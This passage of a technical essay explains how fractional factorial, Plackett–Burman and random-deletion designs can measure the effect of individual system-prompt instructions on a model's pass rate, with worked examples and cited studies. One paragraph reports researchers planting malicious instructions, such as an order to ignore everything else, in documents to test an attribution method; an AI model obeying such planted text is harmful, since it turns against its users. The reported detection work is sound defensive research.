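Reversing both A and B leaves their product unchanged, but D has changed sign, so in this batch D = −AB. The versions with D now average 72% and those without it 68%. An operator who had started with this batch would have concluded that D adds 4 points. Together, the two batches give two equations:

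- First batch: D + (AB + CG + EF) = −4
- Second batch: D − (AB + CG + EF) = +4

Half the sum of the two results gives the main effect of D, which is 0, and half the difference gives the total of the three interactions, which is −4. The data can't show which of the three is responsible, but AB is the most likely because only A and B have main effects. Testing four more versions that cross A and B, with the other five lines in place, would show whether AB is responsible and would also measure the removal effects of A and B directly.

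Rocke describes the same problem at a new chemical plant, where a filtration step took about 80 minutes, twice as long as at older plants. The engineers tested seven possible causes in eight runs of this design. Raising the temperature appeared to save about 17 minutes, but after the foldover, the estimated effect of temperature was close to zero. The saving came from an interaction between the water supply and the rate of adding caustic soda, which had shared a column with temperature in the first eight runs.

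If the operator runs the second batch later, the provider may have changed the model in the meantime. Each instruction appears in half of each batch's prompt versions, so comparing the versions with and without it cancels out a change that raises or lowers all pass rates equally, but not a change in how the model responds to one instruction.

### Resolution

The resolution of a design is the number of letters in its shortest word, written as a Roman numeral. The first eight versions have three-letter words, such as ABD, so their resolution is III. In the foldover, words with an odd number of letters change sign, so they no longer hold across all 16 versions. The shortest remaining words have four letters, so the resolution rises to IV.

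| Resolution | What is mixed | What an estimate can support | Versions for seven instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Main effects with two-way interactions | "This line matters, or some pair that shares its column interacts" | 8 |
| IV | Two-way interactions with each other | "This line matters on average" | 16 |
| V or higher | Two-way interactions only with interactions among three or more | "These two lines interact" | 64 |

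Even these claims require that the more complicated interactions are negligible. At resolution IV, for example, main effects are still mixed with three-way interactions.

The effect of removing a line from the deployed prompt includes all of that line's interactions with other lines. To estimate this effect from a fraction of the possible versions, the operator needs a resolution V design and must still assume that there are no interactions among three or more lines. The 16 versions above contain zero, three, four or seven instructions, so none of them is the deployed prompt with a single line missing.

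Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, gives an example in which a change's average effect differed from its effect on its own. The experiment used a resolution V design to train a small language model with 16 of the 32 combinations of five technical changes, running each combination twice. One change added a gate to the model's attention layers. On its own, the gate lowered the model's prediction error by 0.019. Averaged over the 16 combinations, it raised the error by 0.0018, which was within noise. Sengupta notes that the average doesn't show the effect of removing the gate from the model with all five changes, because the design left that combination out.

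To estimate the effect of removing the gate, one can add its main effect and its four two-way interactions. The sum is +0.0026, too small to distinguish from zero. But the same method, with the interactions subtracted, predicts that adding the gate to the bare model would raise the error by 0.001, and it actually lowered the error by 0.019. That gap is several times the noise between runs, so interactions among three or more changes probably matter here. The estimated removal effect could be wrong by just as much. An operator should therefore test the shortened prompt before deleting a line based on a fractional design.

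### When a fraction is worth using

Small fractions come from industries where every new combination means resetting equipment. Practical constraints can also limit how many combinations a trial uses. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes ENACT, an experiment that varied six features of written feedback to 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff. For logistical reasons, ENACT used 32 of the 64 combinations, chosen so that main effects and two-way interactions were not aliased with one another.

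A program can assemble new prompt versions almost for free. The outputs cost money, and a fractional design doesn't reduce the number needed. A given number of outputs gives each main effect the same standard error whether they come from eight versions or all 128. An operator testing seven lines therefore has little reason to accept the aliasing of a resolution III design.

A fraction is sometimes the better choice. Someone may need to read every version to check that it still makes sense, which is easier with eight versions than with 128. The operator may also want to run every task under every version, so that differences in task difficulty cancel exactly. That takes eight outputs per task with the small fraction and 128 with the full factorial. For a long prompt, a fraction is the only possibility. The standard construction covers 39 lines at resolution IV with 128 versions.

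### Do instructions satisfy the assumptions?

Three assumptions justify the use of a fraction, and JMP's *Fractional Factorial Designs* explains each of them:

- Sparsity: only a few effects are large.
- Hierarchy: main effects are usually larger than interactions, and simple interactions larger than complicated ones.
- Heredity: interactions usually involve factors that have main effects of their own.

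These are generalizations from experience, mostly with physical processes. *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications* (Li, 2006) measured how far they hold in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. It is unclear whether they carry over to sentences in a prompt.

Effect sparsity depends on the response being measured. Many lines in a system prompt apply to few tasks, so plausibly only a handful affect the overall pass rate. But a line that works at all changes compliance with its own request, so if the operator combines compliance with every line into one score, most of the lines may affect that score.

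Some evidence suggests that effects on accuracy are sparse. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) tested 15 common prompt components, such as "Think through this step by step", on school mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model. With each of three 21-prompt versions of their preferred design, they identified the same two harmful components: an instruction to set up equations before computing and one to organize the information in a table. Helpful components were harder to find. On new problems, the three components that looked best raised accuracy by at most 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The model already solved about 83% of the problems without any of them, so there was little room for improvement. Small experiments also tend to make effects look sparse because they miss the minor ones.

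Every prompt in that experiment contained exactly three components, because crowded prompts can confuse a model. Standard fractional factorial designs don't meet this limit, so Xie and colleagues had to search for designs by computer. Because adding one component meant leaving out another, the estimates show only how each component compares with the rest. An operator whose deployed prompt has 15 lines also learns little from such short prompts.

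An analyst who relies on sparsity can also misjudge the noise. With one observation per version and as many effects as versions, the analyst cannot measure random variation separately from the effects. JMP recommends a standard method that assumes most effects are zero and treats their spread as noise. In Sengupta's experiment, 10 of the 15 estimated effects were larger than the noise margin, and this method overestimated the noise by a factor of about six. Prompt experiments can avoid the problem by collecting many outputs per version.

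Hierarchy is the assumption most likely to fail for prompts. In the earlier example, the two redundant lines about testing each have a main effect of +6 points, and their interaction is −6 points. If these were A and B in the eight-version design, line D would appear to have an effect of −6 points, as large as the main effect of either useful line, even though D has no effect.

Contradictory instructions can also produce an interaction as large as the main effects. Suppose one line asks for fewer than 50 words, another asks for at least 150, and the model follows the second when both are present. If every answer is under 50 words when only the first line is present, and no answer is otherwise, then the main effects on the share of answers under 50 words are +50 points for the first line and −50 for the second, and the interaction is −50 points.

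Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested all 231 pairs of 22 instructions that a program can check. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible to satisfy together. Of the other 216, about 12% failed together significantly more often than their separate failure rates predicted. That figure is shaky because it lies above its own published confidence interval, 4.6% to 11.6%. At 12%, a prompt with seven lines would have two or three conflicting pairs, and one with 39 would have nearly 90. The tested instructions were mostly rules about format, length and wording, which probably conflict more than the lines of a typical system prompt. An instruction to output JSON, a strict data format, caused the most conflicts. Other software usually depends on the format, so an operator can leave such a line in place throughout the experiment.

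Most pairs in that study did not conflict detectably, and Lauziere and colleagues found that main effects explained about three quarters of the variation in their experiment. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but a single pair of strongly interacting instructions can still make the result of a resolution III design badly wrong.

Heredity often helps to choose between aliased interactions, as it did for AB, CG and EF. It is less reliable for text. In the experiment by An and colleagues, one manipulative phrasing had almost no main effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro but a strong interaction with the system prompt. The gate in Sengupta's experiment had no detectable main effect either, yet three of the six two-way interactions above the noise margin involved it. (Each of those three might instead be an interaction among the three other changes that shared its column.)

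The wording of the instructions also helps operators guess which ones might interact. Two lines about testing probably overlap, while a line about testing and one about tone probably don't. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that instructions with similar meanings tend to succeed or fail together. For the model DeepSeek-R1, compliance with "clear purpose" and "use unambiguous language" had a correlation of 0.87. An operator who suspects that two instructions interact can leave the column for that interaction unassigned. Rocke describes a laboratory that did this for the one interaction that seemed likely when it tested five variables in eight runs. In the invented prompt, if A and B might interact, the operator can leave D out of the experiment or give it a different column.

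Such guesses need checking on each model. Anand and Chattaraj found that the pattern of conflicts correlated only weakly across their three models, between 0.23 and 0.28.

Crowding many lines into few versions can also bias every estimate in the same direction, which is harder to notice. Suppose each two-way interaction is −0.5 points. In the eight-version design, each main effect shares its column with three interactions, so every estimate is 1.5 points too low. A similar design can fit 31 lines into 32 versions, but each main effect then shares its column with 15 interactions, so every estimate is 7.5 points too low and lines with no main effect all look harmful. The bias is downward because this fraction contains the deployed prompt. The reversed fraction, which contains the empty prompt, would make those lines look helpful, and running both fractions removes the bias.

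Some crowding may come from conflicts between particular instructions. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) scored how strongly pairs of instructions conflict and concluded that these conflicts explain part of the fall in compliance as prompts grow. If so, a few large interactions matter as well as many small ones.

Li also found that most of the large two-way interactions in the published experiments were synergistic, meaning that two settings that each improve the result improve it by more than the sum of their separate effects when combined. Redundant instructions interact in the opposite direction, because each makes the other less useful. Experience from engineering may therefore be a poor guide even to the direction of interactions in prompts.

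### McMillan's experiment

McMillan also ran only some of the combinations, but chose them differently. Besides file length and the contradictory instruction, the experiment varied the position of the marker instruction within the file and the number of configuration files. The four features have 4, 5, 3 and 2 levels, giving 120 combinations. McMillan ran 23 of them, plus a condition with no configuration file, with 50 sessions each. Further sessions on a second codebase and with two other models brought the total to 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions.

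These are the shares of functions with the required marker in the main set of sessions:

| Feature | Levels | Compliance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| File length | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% | 0.16 |
| Position of the instruction | Five positions, top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% | 0.83 |
| Number of files | One, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% | 0.19 |
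| Contradictory instruction | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% | 0.76 |

After correcting for multiple tests, McMillan found no detectable effect of any of the four features or the three two-way interactions tested. For length and contradiction, McMillan also calculated Bayes factors of 0.096 and 0.053, which mean that the data were about 10 and 19 times more probable if the feature had no effect than under the alternative McMillan specified. This is evidence for no effect, which a large p-value alone does not provide.

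The results for position and number of files are weaker. McMillan argues that the confidence intervals, about ±5.9 points around the largest differences, rule out effects above roughly 6 points. But the estimated difference between the top and the bottom of the file was −5.9 points, so its interval runs from about −12 to 0. The 5.9-point margin is also about what you would get by treating the roughly 500 functions in each condition as independent. They came from only 50 sessions, so the true interval is probably wider.

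McMillan calls the design fractional factorial, and it does use a fraction of the combinations, but it has no generators and its features are not balanced against each other. The experiment centers on a reference condition, a single 250-line file with the marker instruction at the top and no contradiction. Eleven conditions, including the reference, vary one feature at a time. Each of three smaller blocks crosses two features in four conditions to test for interactions.

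This layout has an advantage for someone with a prompt already in use. Each comparison shows what happens when one feature of a particular configuration changes, much as a removal effect does, and it doesn't depend on assumptions about interactions. But the estimates are less precise than those from a fractional factorial design. The comparison of file lengths used 200 sessions, and the comparison of the shortest file with the longest used 100. If McMillan had given each feature two levels and run a balanced half of the 16 combinations, with 50 sessions each, every comparison would have used all 400 sessions, and the standard error for shortest against longest would have been about half as large.

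Two levels would have had drawbacks too. Testing only the top and bottom of a file can't show whether models neglect instructions in the middle, which McMillan wanted to know. The contradictory instruction also had to be in a second file, so the experiment could not combine it with the single-file setup. McMillan therefore kept the second file in both conditions and changed only whether it contained the contradiction.

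The shared reference condition may also have produced some of the apparent patterns. Its 67.7% is the highest figure among both the file lengths and the positions. If its 50 sessions went well by chance, 250 lines would look like the best length and the top like the best position.

McMillan also tested Opus 4.6 in the reference condition and in a "worst case" that moved the instruction to the middle, added a second file and included the contradiction. Compliance was 2.8 points higher in the worst case, which was not a significant difference. The three changes are completely aliased in this comparison, so harm from one could have canceled a benefit from another.

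Conditions and tasks, by contrast, were fully balanced, since every condition in the main set ran each of five coding tasks ten times. This mattered because compliance ranged from 45.1% on one task to 84.4% on another, a far larger gap than between any two configurations.

### Designs constructed by language models

An operator might ask a chatbot for the table of versions. In *A systematic assessment of Large Language Models*, first posted in December 2025, Vazquez, Rother and Charles-Gonzalez asked GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 36 designs with 8, 16 or 32 runs and 4 to 26 factors, ten times each. They counted how often the answer was the best known design, meaning one with the highest possible resolution and, among designs with that resolution, the fewest of the shortest words.

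| Design | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 8 runs, 7 factors | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 8 runs, 6 factors | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 16 runs, 7 factors | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 16 runs, 12 factors | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 32 runs, 6 factors | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 32 runs, 8 factors | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Both models could therefore produce the eight-version design above, and usually its 16-version extension. They often failed with more factors. Some tables had missing entries, and in others a factor was present in more or fewer than half of the runs. Vazquez and colleagues recommend textbooks or statistical software for larger designs.

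Newer models probably do better, and this study's request was unusually hard because the models had to return the finished table with no explanation. A coding agent can write a short program that multiplies the columns. But a faulty table looks much like a correct one, so the operator should check it whoever made it. Every instruction should be present in exactly half of the versions, and every pair of instructions should show its four combinations equally often. For resolution IV, every set of three instructions must also show all eight combinations equally often. The first eight versions of the invented prompt fail this last test because A, B and D show only four of the eight.

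## Plackett–Burman and other designs for screening many instructions

Standard fractions have 8, 16, 32 or 64 versions, so a prompt with 11 instructions needs at least 16. In 1946 the English statisticians Robin Plackett and Peter Burman published designs whose size only has to be a multiple of four. They had developed these during the Second World War for engineers who had to study many variables in an anti-aircraft fuse (Box and Bisgaard, 1992, *What Can You Find Out from 12 Experimental Runs?*). A design with 4*N* versions gives the main effects of up to 4*N* − 1 instructions, so 12 versions are enough for 11 instructions. The median instruction file has 39 lines and needs 40 versions, compared with 64 in a standard fraction.

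These designs are meant for screening, a first experiment that separates the few instructions with sizeable effects from the many without. In *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications*, Chang and Li (2026) distinguish geometric designs, in which two effects are either fully aliased or not aliased at all, from non-geometric ones. The eight-version fraction for seven instructions is a geometric Plackett–Burman design. The 12-version design is the smallest non-geometric one, and its errors are quite different.

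### Twelve versions for eleven instructions

Suppose that the invented prompt gains four more lines, H, J, K and L, none of which changes the pass rate. (The letter I already stands for a column of +1s.) The construction starts from one row of 11 signs:

+ + − + + + − − − + −

Each new row is the previous row with its last sign moved to the front, which shifts the other signs one place to the right. Doing this ten times gives 11 rows, including the first. The twelfth row is all minuses, which is the empty prompt.

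| Version | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | J | K | L | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | 69% |
| 2 | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | 65% |
| 3 | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | 79% |
| 4 | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | 65% |
| 5 | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | 67% |
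| 6 | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | 67% |
| 7 | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | 79% |
| 8 | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | 69% |
| 9 | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | 69% |
| 10 | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | 65% |
| 11 | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | 79% |
| 12 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | 67% |

Two columns are orthogonal if each setting of one instruction occurs equally often with each setting of the other. For example, instruction A is present in versions 1, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 11, and B is present in three of those (1, 8 and 9). B is also present in three of the six versions without A (2, 4 and 10), so its effect cancels when one compares the versions with A to those without it. All 55 pairs of columns are balanced in this way.

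This check is worth doing even on a published table. pyDOE's *Plackett-Burman Designs*, a documentation page for a Python package, prints a 12-row table that starts with a row of pluses and ends with a row of minuses. The last row should have pluses in columns 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. Without them, each of those columns has five pluses and seven minuses, so the design is unbalanced.

### Partial aliasing

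Multiplying the columns of A and B gives a plus in versions 1, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 12 and a minus in the rest. No instruction has this column, so no main effect is fully aliased with the interaction of A and B. But the product has the same sign as C's column in four versions and the opposite sign in eight, so the estimate for C includes (4 − 8)/12 = −1/3 of the interaction. The estimates for all nine instructions other than A and B include either plus or minus one third of it. Wu (2017), in *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions*, calls this partial aliasing.

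The interaction in the invented prompt is −4 points, so each of the nine idle estimates is off by about 1.3 points:

| Instruction | True main effect | Estimate from 12 versions | Estimate from the eight-version fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| B | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| C, E, G | 0 | +1.3 each | 0 |
| D | 0 | +1.3 | −4 |
| F | 0 | −1.3 | 0 |
| H, L | 0 | +1.3 each | Not in the design |
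| J, K | 0 | −1.3 each | Not in the design |

The 12-version design spreads the error out without reducing its sum of squares, since nine errors of 4/3 and one error of 4 both give 16. Spreading it out is usually better for screening. With about 4,100 outputs, the standard error of a main effect is 1.4 points, so an error of 4 points would look like a clear effect and could lead someone to delete a line, while an error of 1.3 points is about the size of ordinary noise.

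The eight-version fraction is better when the operator can guess which instructions interact and leave the column for that interaction empty. This doesn't work in the 12-version design, because every interaction adds some bias to the estimates of nine main effects. The 12-version design is better when the operator can't guess which instructions interact and is looking for large effects.

With many interactions of moderate size, the comparison is closer. In the full 12-version design, which tests 11 instructions, each main effect estimate includes a third of each of 45 interactions, some added and some subtracted. If every interaction has a typical size of 1 point and a random sign, the typical error is about 2.2 points. Woods and Lewis (2015), in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, compare this design with a 16-version fraction in which at most four interactions share a column with each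 main effect, so the typical error would be at most 2 points. For seven instructions, the typical error would be 1.3 points with 12 versions and 1.7 with eight.

Crowding is a bigger problem for this design because its many small interactions all have the same sign. If each of the 55 interactions is −0.5 points, every estimate from these 12 versions is 2.5 points too high, and lines with no effect look helpful. Adding the 12 reversed versions (a foldover) removes this error, as it does any error caused by two-way interactions.

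IUPAC's *Plackett−Burman design*, a definition from the international body for chemical terminology, notes that experimenters can assign "dummy factors" to unused columns and use them to estimate measurement noise. In a prompt experiment, repeated outputs already show how large the noise is. If the estimates for the dummy columns vary more than that noise predicts, the excess is a sign of interactions between instructions.

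### Looking for interactions in the same twelve versions

JMP's *Plackett-Burman Designs* advises analysts to assume that only main effects matter. In its example, engineers use 12 runs to test ten factors that might affect a polymer's hardness, and each main effect is partly confounded with 36 interactions. According to JMP, separating these effects would take a fairly large number of extra runs.

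Wu disagrees. Under full aliasing, no analysis of the original eight versions could show whether D or the interaction of A and B caused the −4 points. Under partial aliasing, the two explanations predict different pass rates, so the data can favor one. In the 12-version table, each of the four combinations of A and B occurs three times, with the same pass rate each time. Three effects (A, B and their interaction) therefore explain all 12 pass rates, whereas an explanation without interactions needs all 11 main effects.

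Box and Bisgaard point out that any three of the 11 columns contain all eight combinations of those three factors, four of them twice. If only three instructions turn out to matter, the operator has in effect run a full factorial on them, whichever three they are.

Wu's main example is an experiment on the fatigue life of metal castings, with seven factors in 12 runs. The original 1982 analysis considered only main effects. It identified factors F and D, but D, the heat treatment, appeared to work in the wrong direction. Hamada and Wu later searched for models with interactions and chose one with F and the interaction of F and G. F alone explained 45% of the variation, and adding the interaction raised this to 90%. In the published data, D seems to reduce log lifetime by 0.52, but the interaction of F and G accounts for about 0.31 of that.

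Many different models can fit the same 12 results. Wu notes that 11 factors allow close to a million models that combine the main effects with some of the interactions. Hamada and Wu narrowed the search by assuming sparsity and heredity, but heredity is a doubtful assumption for text. Even 32 versions can be too few. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) measured a small model's question answering with 32 combinations of agent components. Adding all the two-way interactions to the regression raised the share of variation it explained from 0.916 to 0.937. But when the researchers predicted each combination from the other 31, adding the interactions lowered the share from 0.872 to 0.748, because the interactions had mostly fitted noise.

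Engineers search this way because another run is expensive. An operator who suspects that instructions A and B interact can instead collect new outputs from four versions of the prompt: one with both instructions, one with only A, one with only B, and one with neither.

### Starting from both ends of the prompt

Woods and Lewis describe another small design, the systematic fractional replicate, which is little known but suits prompts well. For *k* instructions, it uses 2*k* + 2 versions of the prompt: the empty prompt, each instruction alone, the deployed prompt, and the deployed prompt with one instruction deleted at a time. Seven instructions take 16 versions.

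The design gives each line's removal effect and its effect when added to an empty prompt. For A, these are +4 and +12. Half their sum is +8, which is the main effect if there are no three-way or other odd-numbered interactions. Half of 4 minus 12 is −4, which is the total of A's two-way interactions if there are no more complicated ones. An operator would learn that A matters less in the deployed prompt than on its own. The estimates for the idle lines C to G are correctly zero.

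The estimates are less precise than a full factorial's because each line's estimate uses only four of the versions. For the same total number of outputs, the standard error of a main effect is twice as large as in a full factorial when there are seven lines, and about 4.5 times as large when there are 39.

JMP also suggests definitive screening designs, a newer family. They set each factor to a low, middle and high level, but an instruction has only two levels, present and absent.

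### A new random version for every output

All these designs economize on versions, which cost almost nothing in a prompt experiment. An operator can therefore skip the design altogether:

1. Draw a task.
2. For each instruction, let the program toss a coin to decide whether the prompt includes it.
3. Collect one output and record which instructions were present.
4. After a few thousand outputs, compare the average response with and without each instruction, or fit a regression with all of them at once.

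The columns are then no longer exactly orthogonal, but with thousands of outputs they are very close to it. If the operator collects 4,120 outputs this way, the correlation between the column for D and the product of A and B is typically about 1/√4,120, or 0.016, so the −4 interaction shifts the estimate for D by about 0.06 points.

| | Eight-version fraction | 12-version Plackett–Burman | New random version for each of 4,120 outputs |
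|---|---|---|---|
| Most instructions it can include | 7 | 11 | No fixed limit |
| Errors from the −4 interaction | One of 4 points | Nine of 1.3 points | About 0.06 points on each idle line |
| Effect of more outputs on these errors | None | None | They shrink |
| Standard error of a main effect | 1.4 points | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |

Chance imbalance reduces precision only slightly. The effects of B and of the interaction add about 0.6% to the variance of the estimate for A, because nearly all the variation in pass-or-fail results comes from the tasks and the sampling. With 39 instructions in the regression, the imbalance adds about 1%. The operator can also estimate any two-way interaction from the same data, since each of the four combinations of any two instructions appears in about a quarter of the outputs.

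The program can keep each line with a probability other than 50%. At 90%, the versions of a 39-line prompt contain about 35 lines, and the estimates come closer to removal effects. For A in the invented prompt, the estimate averages 4.8 points, compared with a removal effect of 4 and a main effect of 8. In the earlier example of crowding, a line raises compliance by 60 points alone and by 22 in the full prompt. The estimate for that line is about 26 points when the probability is 90% and 41 when it is 50%.

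This loses some precision, because only a tenth of the outputs lack any given line. With 4,120 outputs, the standard error rises from 1.4 to 2.4 points. But deleting one line at a time from a 39-line prompt would spread the same outputs over 40 versions, 103 to each, and give a standard error of 6.4 points. For long prompts, random deletion at 10% looks like the best compromise between precision and measuring the right thing.

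Leaving each line out of only 10% of the versions can underestimate the effect of redundant lines. If either of two lines is enough to add 12 points, both are missing from only 1% of the versions, and each line appears to be worth 1.2 points. If a fair coin decided whether to include each line, each would appear to be worth 6 points. An operator who is worried about redundancy should use a fair coin for the first experiment.

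### What still favors few versions

A small design can still be cheaper. Many providers store the model's intermediate work on the beginning of a prompt and charge less when a later request begins with exactly the same text. With twelve versions, each would be reused hundreds of times and get this discount, but a random version of a 39-line prompt will almost never recur. Placing the lines under test after all the fixed text keeps most of the discount for random versions, although moving a line may change its effect.

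Someone can also read all 12 versions of the prompt to check that each still makes sense. Deleting lines at random can leave a reference to "the exception above" after the exception has been removed, or keep a line that permits an action while removing the one that limits it. Nobody will check 4,000 prompts for these problems, so with that many the operator would have to look for linked lines beforehand and treat them as one instruction.

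A compromise is to draw about 200 random versions and generate about 20 outputs from each. The −4 interaction would then shift the idle estimates by about 0.3 points, still far below the noise. The operator should treat outputs from the same version as a cluster when calculating standard errors, because they share that version's interactions.

With fewer than a few dozen versions, choosing each version's lines at random is risky. A line may be missing from nearly every version, or two lines may almost always appear together, so a designed table is worth using.

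### Three instructions per prompt

In a study published in May 2026, Xie and colleagues showed how much balance matters in a small experiment. Each prompt contained exactly three of their 15 instructions, which allows 455 possible prompts. They compared nine ways of choosing 21 of these, and ran Llama 3.1 8B on the same 200 arithmetic problems with each chosen prompt, which gave 4,200 outputs per set of 21.

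With 63 places for 15 instructions, a balanced design should use each instruction in four or five prompts and put each pair of instructions together about equally often. The pairs can't be perfectly balanced, because the 21 prompts contain only 63 pairs and there are 105 to cover. At least 42 pairs never appear together, so the experiment provides no direct evidence of how the instructions in those pairs interact.

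Xie and colleagues searched by computer for tables that were good on both counts. They tuned three of them using a pilot of 800 outputs, which tested the empty prompt and each instruction alone on 50 problems. In the tuned tables, the least precise estimate had a standard error 1.2 to 1.4 times that of the most precise. The ratio was 2.9 for a table drawn at random, and 7.6 for a quick method that balanced how often each instruction appeared but did badly on pairs.

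To test the findings, the researchers then built two prompts for each table, one from the three instructions that looked best and one from the three that looked worst, and ran both on ten samples of 100 new problems. The harmful instructions were easy to find. For eight of the nine tables, the "worst" prompt lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points. The two harmful instructions described earlier were both among the worst three in nearly all nine tables.

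The best of the nine "helpful" prompts gained 1.8 points (standard error 1.6), which is compatible with no gain. Six of the nine gained nothing or lost accuracy. A search over nine tables would also probably produce one positive result by chance.

The results on new problems hardly support Xie and colleagues' conclusion that their tuned tables have a narrow but defensible advantage. The random table's helpful prompt raised accuracy by 1.1 points, the same gain as one of the tuned tables, and its harmful prompt lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, among the largest drops. The researchers attribute this to luck, since only one of the random table's instructions had passed both of their statistical checks. But none of the instructions in the tuned table behind the 1.8-point gain reached significance in the full regression. The tuned table whose regression fitted the original data best, explaining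 95% of the variation, was the only one of the nine that failed to identify a harmful set of instructions, and it didn't identify a useful helpful set either.

The experiment could have avoided the problem of balance with the same 4,200 outputs by running each of the 200 problems under 21 randomly chosen sets of three instructions, with a new draw for every problem. Each instruction would then have appeared in about 840 outputs, give or take 26, and each pair of instructions would have appeared together in about 120. The comparison of nine tables is useful to someone who can run only 21 different prompts, but this experiment ran on a local server and had no obvious reason for that limit.

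### Sparse regression on random deletions

Some prompts have more fragments than the number of versions an operator can test, especially if the fragments are the sentences of long documents. Ordinary regression then has no unique answer, because many sets of effects fit the data equally well. Woods and Lewis describe "supersaturated" designs for this situation in industry. One of their examples tests ten factors in six runs. Any two columns in it have a correlation of plus or minus one third, so the estimate of each main effect is distorted by all the others. The method works only if few effects are large.

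The lasso, a form of regression, turns that assumption into arithmetic. It chooses the effects that minimize

sum of squared prediction errors + *λ* × sum of the absolute sizes of the effects

The second term penalizes every nonzero effect, so the lasso sets most effects to exactly zero. A larger *λ* leaves fewer effects in the model. Analysts usually choose *λ* by checking how well the model fitted with each candidate value predicts held-out data.

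Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use the lasso to find which parts of a text led a model to produce a particular statement:

1. Take the statement that the model produced from the full text.
2. Delete each sentence of the text with probability one half.
3. Compute the probability that the model would now produce exactly the same statement, and convert it to log-odds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random deletions, then fit a lasso to the results. The weight of each sentence is its score.

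In one example, ContextCite needs only 32 sets of deletions for a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences matter, and the effect of removing both is close to the sum of their separate effects. The researchers also planted malicious instructions, such as an order to ignore everything else, in documents. ContextCite gave the planted instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time.

So few evaluations are enough because a single statement usually depends on a handful of sentences, and because the method reads a probability directly from the model, without sampling. A pass rate has to be estimated from sampled outputs. With 32 pass-or-fail outputs, the standard error of each main effect would be about 16 percentage points. Sparse regression reduces the number of versions needed, but the number of outputs needed still depends on the noise.

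Deleting one line at a time is also much less wasteful when there is no sampling noise. For a 39-line prompt, forty evaluations give the exact effect of removing each line on the probability of one fixed answer. For longer texts, *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates these effects with less computation, for example by first using a smaller model to discard unimportant passages. Random deletions work better when there are hundreds of fragments, or when redundant lines would mask each other's effects if deleted one at a time.

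Methods of this kind are suited to investigating an incident after it happens. A company in xAI's position would have the offensive posts, the prompt and full access to the model, so it could measure how much each appended line raised the probability of each post. But this is the probability of the post's exact wording. Deleting a line about tone could make a post far less probable while the model kept producing equally offensive posts in another style, so the company would still have to sample new outputs without the suspected lines.

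The lasso in ContextCite estimates a separate effect for each sentence, which can go wrong when words depend on each other. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the meaning comes from "never" and "fails" together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looks for such combinations among up to about 1,000 fragments by deliberately aliasing effects. If only a few effects are large, a well-chosen fraction of the full design will put most of them in separate columns. SPEX then has to identify which of the many effects aliased in each column is the large one.

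In the eight-version fraction, for example, column D gave an estimate of −4, which could come from D, AB, CG, EF or something more complicated. Suppose we rerun the eight versions with A switched in each, adding it where it was absent and removing it where it was present, but keep the original signs in the calculation. If the estimate becomes +4, the responsible effect must involve A. If switching B also reverses the sign, and switching any other instruction does not, the effect is AB. SPEX switches whole groups of fragments at once, in patterns borrowed from error-correcting codes, so it needs far fewer repetitions than there are fragments.

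In tests on reviews and question answering, SPEX predicted the effect of random deletions up to 20% better than methods without interactions, but it needed about 20,000 evaluations for 100 fragments. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) matched its accuracy with about a tenth as many. It deletes fragments at random and fits a set of decision trees, which find an interaction most easily when its parts also matter separately. This was usually the case in the paper's data, where more than 80% of the combinations obtained by dropping one fragment from the largest interactions were also among the largest effects.

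This is some support for heredity in text. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) adds support for sparsity, since the largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce a model's outputs closely. But these results concern how a model responds to a single input. Different interactions may matter for different tasks, so an average over thousands of tasks could contain many small interactions. Also, the fragments in the two SPEX studies were mostly words, sentences and patches of images, not instructions.

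Modeling interactions may be unnecessary if the aim is only to find the important parts. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) used a lasso without interactions to find which attention heads (small components inside the network) a model needs for arithmetic. With 300 evaluations, the method did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500, although it searched 1,024 heads and ProxySPEX only 96. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ProxySPEX, whose developers had used 5,000 evaluations for a similar search. For a 39-line prompt, the sample sizes that Butler and colleagues tested would mean roughly 400 to 1,650 random versions. An operator who already plans to collect 4,000 outputs, each from its own random version, can fit the main effects first and then try the interactions without collecting more.

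## Sequential testing and experiments in stages

All the designs so far fix the number of outputs in advance. This is wasteful when an effect is large, because the first few hundred outputs may be enough to detect it. A sequential test checks the results as they come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough. An experiment in stages uses early results to choose which prompt versions to run next. Both can save many outputs, but they need different statistics from an ordinary test.

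### Why repeated looks invalidate an ordinary test

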